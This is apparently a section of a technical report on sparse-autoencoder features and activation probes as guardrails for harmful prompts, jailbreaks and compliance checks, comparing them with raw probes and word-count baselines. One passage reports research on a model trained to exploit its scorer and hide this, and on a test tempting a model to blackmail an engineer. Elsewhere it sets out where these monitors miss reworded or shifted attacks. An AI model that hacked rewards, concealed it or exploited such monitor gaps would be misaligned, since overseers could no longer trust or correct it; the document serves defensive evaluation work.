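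### Why single numbers mix concepts, and how an SAE separates them

A language model appears to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. It can do this by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model represents cooking as (1, 0), law as (−0.5, 0.87) and chemistry as (−0.5, −0.87). The first number changes whenever any of the three comes up, and a value of −0.5 could mean law or chemistry. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. Neurons, the individual units inside the model's layers, may likewise each respond to several unrelated subjects.

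An SAE is a small network that tries to recover the separate directions. Its encoder compares the activation h with a long list of directions, usually several times as many as h has numbers, and gives each one a value:

z = f(Wh + b).

Each row of W is a direction, b is a list of offsets, and f sets most of the values to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

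ĥ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could use all its features at once, and they would be no easier to interpret than the original activations. Training requires a large collection of activations but no concept labels. Some variants enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold and zeroes anything below it.

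In a toy example, h = (1.5, 0.2) and there are four encoder directions, each with an offset of −0.5. The function f replaces negative values with zero.

| Feature | Direction | Value before f | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1.5 − 0.5 = −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 0 |

Only the first feature fires. If the decoder uses the same four directions, it rebuilds the activation as (1.0, 0), with a squared error of 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. Most of that error comes from the offset, which shrank the first number from 1.5 to 1.0. A TopK or JumpReLU SAE could avoid the shrinkage but might still drop the weak signal in the second number.

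That matters if the detector needs the weak signal. Suppose harmful prompts give (1.5, 0.2) and harmless ones give (1.5, −0.2). The SAE encodes both as (1.0, 0, 0, 0), so no classifier on the features can tell them apart, while a probe on the raw activations with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly. Training does little to correct this, because losing the second number adds only 0.04 to the error.

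### How features get their labels

A new feature is an unlabeled number. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual way to label one in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They show a language model the texts on which the feature fires most strongly, some on which it fires less strongly, and random texts on which it doesn't fire, then ask the model what makes the feature fire. To test the answer, they have the model predict how strongly the feature fires on further texts and compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual values.

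The average of these scores over all features can be misleading. An SAE could get an excellent average because it has thousands of rare features that each track one pair of words, even if a few unreadable features fire constantly and produce most of its output. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

Even a feature with a good score can be a poor detector. When it fires weakly, the text often doesn't fit the label. It can also fail to fire on text that does fit, sometimes because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a "weapons" feature might not fire on a message about crossbows if another feature covers crossbows. Labelling starts from texts on which the feature fires, so it can easily overlook these gaps, and a guardrail that uses the feature could miss attacks as a result.

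Explaining features one by one is also expensive, and safety topics are rare in ordinary text. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cut the cost of explanation by 55% by simulating a feature's behaviour on segments of text. They also devised a measure for choosing promising SAEs before explaining their features. They published 1,758 explained features on pornography, politics, violence and terror. Builders can use these features to write rules, but a feature for violence will probably fire on a news report as well as on a threat.

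### Writing rules on labelled features

The most transparent way to use an SAE is to write a rule such as "block if feature 812 exceeds 3". The rule resembles a keyword filter that matches concepts instead of words, and the log can record which concept triggered the block.

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, built a guardrail entirely from such rules. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B model, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Only 473 features fired to any meaningful extent. Of these, 339 responded to punctuation, common words or boilerplate, including one that fired on the word "here" in "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario", a phrase that opened every prompt in the dataset. The other 134 responded to meaningful content, such as crime and ways to evade the police.

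These features still mixed concepts. All 134 fired strongly on several categories of harm, and 131 fired on "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". This is partly because that category covers many of the training prompts. But the mixing means that a rule can't show which kind of harm it detected.

Aswal and Hudelot then tested several ways of combining the features on 250 harmless prompts and 250 harmful ones disguised as indirect questions. A feature counts as firing when its activation exceeds its average by a set number of standard deviations.

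| Check | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 134 features fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least eight features fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| All 134 features fire | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a 1-billion-parameter text classifier | 39.2% | 0% |
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |

The eight-feature rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard, but it also blocked more than one in five ordinary questions, which is too many for a public service. The rule also lost much of its transparency, because each feature has several meanings and knowing that all eight fired together explains little. The result probably suffered because the SAE was trained without harmless text and was applied to the model's first layer, where activations reflect little of the context. The test also didn't include a probe on raw activations, so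 it can't show whether the features helped.

Smith and colleagues compared a detector that used the single best SAE feature for harmful intent with a linear probe on the raw activations. The single-feature detector couldn't fit even its training data, while the probe fitted it perfectly. A rule on one feature may work for concepts that the SAE isolates, but harmful intent doesn't seem to be one of them.

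### Rakuten's detector of personal data

Most SAE probes use a classifier trained on many features rather than a rule based on a single feature. The best evidence for them comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire sells interpretability tools and wrote the report with Rakuten, its client, so both companies have a stake in the results.

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from English and Japanese messages to its AI agents before processing them further. To protect users' privacy, the developers could train the detector only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones.

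They ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model, which writes the replies. They passed each token's layer 12 activation through an SAE encoder with 32,768 features, eight times as many as the 4,096 numbers in each activation. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then labelled each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none.

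The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and is high only when both are. Llama 3.1 8B reached 51% when the developers asked it in a prompt to find the personal data. The probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, two commercial models that did about as well when prompted.

These figures support probes in general. The 51% figure comes from comparing a trained classifier with an untrained prompt, and Goodfire notes that the cost savings apply to raw probes too. The evidence for SAE features in particular comes from a separate comparison, in which the SAE probe lost less recall than the raw probes when the developers moved from synthetic messages to real ones. The raw probes included extensively tuned attention probes.

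DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the developers had fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at marking the exact boundaries of each item and beat it on a looser measure that requires finding at least half of the item. For a company that needs only this one detector, the fine-tuned model looks like the better choice. Goodfire's main argument for the probe is that adding more detectors to the same activations takes almost no extra compute and leaves the existing detectors unchanged.

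### Comparisons that favour raw probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison of SAE probes with probes on raw activations, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each example, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. To build an SAE probe, they averaged each feature separately over the positive and negative training examples, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most, and ran logistic regression on those. They tried five methods on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

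Anyone who tries enough SAE probes will find one that beats other methods on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on validation data, first from the five raw methods alone and then from those methods plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Average performance also did not improve with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data.

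They also tested eight tasks under distribution shift, for example by translating the test sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on raw activations again did better overall than the SAE probe. The researchers write in a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that they wanted SAEs to perform better, but that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

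Smith and colleagues got a similar result on a task much closer to what a guardrail does. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent and tested them on new datasets with jailbreaks held out from training. The harmless examples included harmful requests inside innocent instructions, such as counting the words in a text or listing synonyms, so the probes couldn't succeed just by recognising dangerous subjects. The linear probe on raw activations scored above 0.999 AUROC on the new data. SAE probes with about 20 features did nearly as well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

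After this and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. The two studies are less independent than they look, because they share two authors and use the same base model, layer and family of SAEs. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026), a single-author preprint, adds evidence from other models. It introduces SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets.

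| Model | Raw probe AUROC | SAE probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The results point in the same direction as the earlier studies, but the gaps are suspiciously large. A score of 0.477 on Llama 3.1 8B is slightly worse than guessing, although Rakuten's detector extracted useful features from the same model. Some of the gap may come from a poorly suited SAE or a mismatch in how the experiment applied it. Rahman reports that wider SAEs, other layers and nonlinear classifiers didn't remove the gap.

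### Why the results disagree

Goodfire was surprised that its SAE probes won and offers several explanations.

Evidence is mixed on whether SAE features help when there is too little clean training data to find a good direction among thousands of raw numbers. In the tests on 113 tasks, SAE probes brought no average gain at any amount of data. They also brought none when Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels. Goodfire reports an advantage with noisy labels. Both results could be right, because Goodfire's label errors were milder. They only turned one kind of personal data into another, so a mislabelled phone number still counted as personal data.

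The move from synthetic to real messages may have been a larger distribution shift than those in earlier studies. This is hard to test because nobody has measured the shifts on a common scale. DeepMind's test was perhaps too easy to reveal any benefit from SAEs, since the raw probe was already almost perfect. But McKenzie and colleagues trained raw probes on synthetic conversations and found that they performed well on six other datasets, so raw probes trained on synthetic data don't always fail on other data.

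**Language.** In Goodfire's experiments, SAE probes beat raw probes on Japanese and mixed-language data but not on English alone. That fits the earlier results, which came mostly from English. But each language setting used its own SAE, and the Japanese setting also used a different version of Llama, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the SAE.

**Smaller SAEs.** Rakuten's SAE has eight features for each number in the activation, while earlier work mostly used about 32. A larger SAE may split a concept into many narrow features, and a classifier trained on little data may miss some of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that size made little difference on familiar data, but they tested distribution shift only with a large SAE, so this explanation remains open. It would be easy to test.

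Rakuten's detector judges single tokens, while the other studies mostly judged whole prompts. But what a detector looks for may matter more than whether it judges tokens or prompts. Phone numbers and email addresses follow simple, common patterns, and an SAE trained on web text has probably learned features for them. Harmful intent is vaguer and depends on the whole request. Smith and colleagues note that the SAE probes in the 113-task study did better on simple tasks where one feature was highly relevant. The simplicity of the target seems the most plausible explanation for Rakuten's result, although nobody has tested it on Rakuten's data.

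The choice of classifier may also have contributed. Rakuten's main raw probe used XGBoost, which is based on decision trees. These trees usually split on one number at a time, which suits SAE features but not a direction spread across 4,096 raw numbers. The developers also tried logistic regression and kept the classifier that worked best for each kind of input. If they chose using synthetic data, they may have rejected a linear probe that would have done better on real messages.

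An older disagreement about SAE features is explained by how detectors combine tokens. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers for biology-related misuse and found a slight advantage for SAE features. According to Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, the advantage came from taking each feature's maximum over all tokens before training the classifier, which made the classifier more sensitive to evidence scattered through a prompt. Taking the maximum hardly helped in DeepMind's test, perhaps because the model had already gathered the evidence in the token that ends the user's message. Kantamneni and colleagues later got similar results from raw activations with attention pooling. A builder who compares an SAE probe that takes the maximum over tokens with a raw-activation probe on the last token may therefore be measuring the effect of the pooling rule.

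### What the reconstruction loses

None of these explanations accounts for why SAE probes do worse than raw ones. Rahman attributes the gap to the reconstruction objective, which rewards an SAE for preserving whatever varies most. A direction that varies little can still separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, as the second number did in the toy case. Consistent with this, adding the raw activations to the SAE features recovered 88–106% of the raw probe's performance.

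Smith and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training linear probes on the rebuilt activation ĥ instead of h. These probes could use every number in ĥ, so any drop in performance came from information the SAE had lost, not from the limit on features. Performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks. An SAE that barely reduces performance in validation can therefore reduce it much more when attacks change.

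The usual quality score for SAEs, variance explained, can hide this loss. It measures the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. Suppose the first number in the toy activation is 1.5 or −1.5, and the second is 0.2 or −0.2, each with equal chance. Their variances are 2.25 and 0.04. An SAE that reproduces the first number perfectly and discards the second, which carries the useful signal, still explains 2.25 / 2.29, or 98.3%, of the variance.

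Real models can be more lopsided than that. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few enormous values put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If that direction's share is w and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w).

On Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The second figure is the more useful one to request when buying an SAE-based guardrail.

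The same effect makes some features unstable. A TopK SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run finds a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. A rule that relies on one of those features might therefore refer to a feature that no longer exists after retraining. In the affected models, only 4–39.5% of the top features recurred across training runs. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised that share to 73–99.5%.

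This instability probably doesn't explain the negative results on Gemma 2 9B, where 92% of the top features recurred without any correction. Delisle and Tan also didn't test a detector, so it is unknown whether their correction would make SAE probes more accurate.

Researchers also disagree about what the probing results mean for SAEs as a whole. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argues that even a perfect SAE might not beat a raw probe, because a classifier restricted to a few clear concepts need not generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use the feature labels, for example to remove features they recognise as irrelevant. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind study and the 113-task study, replies that a large gap on harmful intent still suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. On either view, if the raw probe catches more attacks,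 it is the better choice for the verdict.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a test similar to Marks's. They labelled the eight features that mattered most for each of three tasks, had OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance, and removed the least relevant. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the top eight included a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved AUROC under distribution shift by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks. On the third, they report an increase of 0.077 but conclude that the task needed all eight features, which makes sense only if performance fell. The gains are modest, and three tasks are too few to show whether removing less relevant features generally helps.

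### Using features to check a detector

Features have been more useful for finding mistakes in training data. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. Every harmful prompt was an instruction, so all the questions were in the harmless set. A raw probe could have learned to detect punctuation and still scored well in validation. They fixed the data before the final comparison, so the SAE features may have helped the raw probe outperform the detector that used them.

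A builder can also find such a shortcut without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by running a raw probe over a large body of ordinary text and reading the passages that scored highest. A builder who has no SAE for the relevant model can do this with little effort. Alternatively, since the fault lies in the data, they can examine it with any open model that already has a labelled SAE.

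Rahman proposes InterpGuard, in which a raw probe screens every prompt. The system runs the SAE only when the probe fires, then shows a reviewer the labels of the strongest features. The raw probe reached 0.957 AUROC on datasets held out from training. For 98% of harmful prompts, the ten strongest features included at least one with a safety-related label. That figure means little without the same figure for harmless prompts that set off the probe. If a programmer's question about killing a process also activates a feature labelled "violence", the labels won't help a reviewer dismiss the alarm. The labels also describe what the SAE found in the activation, which may not be what made the raw probe fire.

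The main obstacles to using an SAE are training a good one and checking its labels, which the builder has to do again for each new model. Computation is a smaller obstacle. An encoder the size of Rakuten's needs about 134 million multiplications per token, which is over 30,000 times as many as a linear probe but under 2% of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses to process the token. Running the SAE only on flagged prompts saves some of this computation.

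### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has continued to work on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. The company has also developed a method that replaces the list of features with prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One writes a short description of a single activation, and the other produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. As with an SAE, training reduces the reconstruction error, but the information now has to pass through text.

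That objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variance. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning.

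The method has helped researchers investigate models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with the method but no access to the training data found the cause in 12% of runs, while agents with SAEs almost never did.

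The descriptions also contain made-up claims. The Decoder reports that claims about general themes were right about 64% of the time, while specific details such as quotations or numbers were right only 24% of the time. The researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens and then confirm them by other means, which a guardrail can't do if it has to decide within a fraction of a second.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic has so far used the method to test models before release. Live use is unrealistic because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, which is longer than many chatbot replies. To check whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, which required roughly 25,000 tokens of description. Even that sample could miss a short passage. In a test that tempted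 the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the passages where the model stated its suspicion.

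## Testing whether a detector reads meaning or surface wording

A detector can score well on a test by using a shortcut it learned from the training data instead of responding to the property it is named after. Five tests help show whether it does this: comparing the detector with a classifier that only counts words, trying it on a new source of data, trying it on a new kind of harm, changing the rule it should apply, and retesting it whenever the monitored model changes. These tests don't cover deliberate evasion, so a detector that passes all five can still fail on inputs designed to defeat it, or when someone trains a model against it.

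An ordinary test score can't replace these tests because it depends so much on the dataset. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B internally represents a prompt as harmful. They trained a probe, a small neural network, on the last token's activation in the final layer, using the same design for three datasets. Its F1 score was 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. The WildJailbreak test contained no jailbreaks because Khatri and colleagues kept only the plain requests. The 99% score probably reflects how easy those requests are to classify more than how good the probe is.

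Even 83% is less impressive than it sounds. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 10,000 BeaverTails examples, 58% of them harmful. A detector that flagged every example would have a precision of 58% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 74%. Khatri and colleagues also report no text-only baseline, so we can't tell from their results whether the activations added any information beyond the text.

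### Comparing the detector with word counts

A simple text-only baseline counts the words and two-word phrases in each text, gives rare ones more weight, and runs logistic regression on the weighted counts. It should use the same training and test sets as the detector. If it scores as well as the detector, the test provides no evidence that the detector uses anything beyond vocabulary.

Sadhu and colleagues applied this check to regulatory compliance, where a detector judges whether a case breaks a written rule. They built an activation score, mostly on Llama 3.2 1B. The score uses the direction between the mean activations of cases that follow a rule and cases that break it, and ten labelled pairs are enough to fit that direction. They compared the score with word counts on seven public benchmarks.

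| Benchmark | Word counts (AUROC) | Activation score (AUROC) | Solvable from word counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | Yes |
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | Yes |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | 0.871 | Yes |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | Yes |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | No |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | No |

The shortcuts have different causes. OmniCompliance cases originally stated the outcome, such as a fine of €725,000. Deleting that field lowered the activation score only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the rest of the description also gives away the answer. On SafePyramid, the wording of the rule predicts the label, while the conversation alone does not. Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench, but the style of the documents still predicts which ones break the rules. On DynaBench, a classifier using word counts reached 0.982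 only when trained on part of the test set. When trained on the benchmark's own training set, it did little better than guessing. Such a shortcut makes a test uninformative even if nobody could exploit it in practice.

The activation score also showed little advantage on the two benchmarks that word counts couldn't solve. Its lead on FlexBench was within the margin of error, and on IFEval it did not beat simple counts of formatting features in any of seven categories.

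A tougher comparison on OmniCompliance used a direction that separates positive film reviews from negative ones. It averaged 0.914 across the benchmark's 20 regulatory domains without any compliance training, presumably because descriptions of violations sound negative. Before running the experiments, Sadhu and colleagues had decided that their score should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains, but it did so in 11.

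They also found that an AUROC of 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a probe whose builder has searched for the best layer. Random directions put through the same search over 17 layers had an average AUROC of 0.714. Violations and compliant cases differ in so many ways that a random direction will partly separate them in some layer, and the search selects that layer.

Word counts can be too weak a baseline. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested detectors on 15 open models using 2,248 requests whose wording is misleading about whether they are harmful. Some are harmful requests inside a legitimate-sounding argument, and others are harmless requests that use violent words, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". One detector was Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the average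 activations of harmful and harmless prompts. All the methods below were trained on 2,000 examples of each class.

| Method | Median AUROC on reworded requests |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 |
| Word counts | 0.75 |
| Sentence embeddings with logistic regression | 0.794 |
| Linear probe | 0.809 |
| Sentence embeddings with a small neural network | 0.811 |

The linear probe on activations outperformed word counts, but embeddings from a small separate model did about as well as the probe, so most of what the probe used was available from the text. The probe's one clear advantage was on harmful requests with a persuasive argument, where it beat logistic regression on embeddings by 0.11 in a typical model and was clearly ahead in all 15 models. On familiar data, every method scored at least 0.96 and the methods barely differed.

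### Trying a new source of data

The next test withholds an entire dataset from training and scores the detector on it. Splitting one dataset at random isn't enough, because both halves share the habits of whoever wrote it. A detector fails this test if its score drops sharply on the withheld dataset or if a classifier that uses only word counts matches it.

Sadhu and colleagues pooled eleven datasets: OmniCompliance, three on professional advice in finance, law and medicine, and seven on harmful content. They tested on each dataset in turn after training on the other ten. The activation score and word counts both averaged 0.728 AUROC in this test. The activation score averaged 0.849 when trained and tested on the same source. Its 0.728 average used the full training pool, and fell to 0.707 with ten labelled pairs from each source and to 0.556 with ten pairs in total.

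Despite the tie, the two methods differed widely on some datasets. The activation score won on five datasets and word counts on six. On legal advice, word counts led by 0.865 to 0.549. On OmniCompliance, the activation score led by 0.783 to 0.523. Sadhu and colleagues treat OmniCompliance as the cleanest comparison because they had removed the stated outcomes, which also removed the obvious lexical shortcuts.

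That is evidence that activations can carry something that word counts miss, but the remaining words still helped predict the label. A word counter trained on OmniCompliance itself scored 0.896 after the same deletion. The gap of 0.26 therefore shows that the activation direction carried over from other sources when the word weights didn't. The direction could be detecting meaning, but it could also be detecting a general tone of wrongdoing.

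In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) made the new data harder by keeping the topic constant. Each pair contrasts a harmful request with legitimate work on the same subject, similar to deploying malware versus analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the pairs, and he reviewed them by hand. He trained difference-of-means probes for five models on 100 openly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The probes scored 0.996–0.999 AUROC on a broad test, but only 0.701–0.860 on the 70 pairs of his main test set. Two text-only baselines fell much further, from 0.976 and 0.987 to 0.535 and 0.567. The probes had therefore learned more than vocabulary, though much of what they had learned was the topic.

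Better training data seems to fix much of this. Schwarz also fitted probes on requests from 43 categories, using a method that accounts for the spread of activations. On three of the models, these probes reached 0.945–0.974 on the same 70 pairs, none of which they had trained on. Both the data and the method had changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar recovery for probes that detect deception in Google's Gemma 3 models. After training on varied writing styles, the probes averaged 0.979–0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. Kumar attributes the earlier failures to narrow training data.

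Training directly on matched pairs worked best, with AUROCs of 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs. But a classifier based on word counts, trained the same way, reached 0.955. The language models that wrote the pairs evidently left clues in the wording, so even matched examples need a text-only baseline.

### Why a direction that transfers still needs a new threshold

Sadhu and colleagues also moved their score between the 20 domains within OmniCompliance. It ranked almost as well after the move, with average AUROC falling from 0.952 to 0.943, but its thresholds transferred less well. A threshold that gave a 5% false positive rate in its own domain typically gave 7% in another, and at least 26% in the worst 5% of moves.

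This can happen because texts from a new setting share features that have nothing to do with the label, such as legal jargon. Suppose these features add the same list of numbers, d, to every activation. The score becomes

w · (h + d) = w · h + w · d,

so every score moves by the same amount, w · d. If harmless texts used to score between 0 and 2 and harmful ones between 3 and 5, a threshold of 2.5 separated them perfectly. After a shift of 2, harmless texts score between 2 and 4 and harmful ones between 5 and 7. The order hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 1, but the old threshold now flags most of the harmless texts. Moving it to 4.5 restores perfect separation.

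The remedy is to label some examples from the new setting and use them to choose the threshold. Text classifiers need this too. At its standard threshold, Qwen3Guard flagged so few regulatory violations that its F1 was 0.16. Recalibrating on compliance cases raised its F1 to about 0.8, and ten labelled pairs were enough for most of the gain. Ten pairs can correct a large shift, but achieving a false positive rate well below 1% still requires thousands of harmless examples.

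The choice of harmless examples also matters. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless requests with alarming words, their linear probe caught far more harmful requests than the model refused. At that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of harmless questions in jailbreak-style wrappers, while the model refused only 4% of them.

Changing a probe's threshold can't fix errors in how it ranks harmful and harmless requests. With the thresholds from their original training sources, Schwarz's probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs but also flagged 69–99% of their harmless partners. At the same thresholds, the probes had flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so a low false positive rate on that benchmark didn't predict a low rate on the pairs. Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive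 rate was 23–33%.

Yet the harmful request in a pair scored higher than the harmless one 83–93% of the time. To see how both can be true, suppose that the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 7, while those about burglary score 5 and 3. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful burglary request also flags the harmless malware request.

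### Trying a new kind of harm

A detector may transfer to a new dataset because the dataset contains a familiar kind of harm, so Sadhu and colleagues withheld a whole family of datasets at a time. The resulting averages were close to guessing. A direction trained only on the four datasets about compliance and professional advice averaged 0.552 on the seven about harmful content, and one trained only on those seven averaged 0.476 on the other four.

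The second average combines two opposite results. The direction from harmful content still scored 0.784 on OmniCompliance, which supports the idea of a broad signal for wrongdoing. But on two of the four datasets, which cover advice about finance and law, it scored 0.294 and 0.314. Scores that far below 0.5 mean the detector usually ranks acceptable cases as more suspicious than violations, and an operator who saw only the average would not know this.

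The failure also affects methods other than differences of means. GradSafe, a detector based on the model's gradients, scored 0.908 on OmniCompliance when its reference examples came from compliance data, and 0.564 when they came from its original safety data. These results fit the *NeuroFilter* finding that privacy violations in different settings have nearly perpendicular directions. A builder should therefore train on each family of harm that the guardrail has to catch, and a buyer should ask for results for each family.

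### Changing the rule

Many organisations want a guardrail to enforce their own written policy. Suppose the policy requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept some for 400. A detector that flags this case may have compared the two numbers, or it may have responded to a description that sounds like a data breach. To find out which, a tester can change the policy and leave the case alone. If the policy now allows 500 days, the verdict should change.

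Sadhu and colleagues use the term "rule blindness" for a detector's failure to change its verdicts when the governing rule is deleted or swapped. On OmniCompliance, their activation score had an AUROC of 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from an unrelated domain. They refitted the score for each condition, so it could have learned to use the rule. Removing the case and keeping the rule lowered the AUROC to 0.563, which shows that the test can detect the loss of information the score relies on. Four larger models gave nearly the same results.

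Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard apply fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule, so they can't pass this test, though they may still do the job they were built for. Latent Policy Guard is a more serious case because it takes a custom policy as input. On DynaBench, it scored 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated one, and 0.913 with no policy. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the policy pushed useful parts of the conversation out of the model's limited input.

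Swapping rules on an existing benchmark can let a detector pass just by detecting how strict the rule sounds. This happens if every case with a permissive rule is labeled "compliant" and every case with a strict rule is labeled "violation". To prevent this, Sadhu and colleagues paired each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one example, a bank wants to use simplified checks on a dormant account holding $2,500, and the rule allows this only below a set balance.

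| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: below $1,000 for retail, below $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B: below $5,000 for retail, below $1,000 for institutional | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule's row and each scenario's column contains one violation and one compliant case, so knowing only the rule or only the scenario leaves the chance of a violation at 50%.

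Adding up separate evidence from the rule and the scenario doesn't work either. Suppose a detector gives rules A and B the values a and b, gives the retail and institutional scenarios the values r and i, and flags a case when the sum exceeds a threshold t. To get all four cases right, it needs

a + r > t and b + i > t, but a + i ≤ t and b + r ≤ t.

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + r + i > 2t, but adding the last two gives a + b + r + i ≤ 2t, a contradiction. A word counter adds up evidence in this way, so it can't get every case in the table right. A detector has to combine the rule with the scenario by finding the limit for the right type of account and comparing it with the balance.

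Sadhu and colleagues built 200 such sets of four cases across eight regulatory domains. A simple numeric comparison determines each label, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. Random guessing gets all four cases in a set right 6.25% of the time.

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Activation score | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
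| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering immediately | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Most of the detectors do worse than guessing in the last column because a detector that ignores the rule gives the same verdict in both rows, and so gets half the cases in every set wrong.

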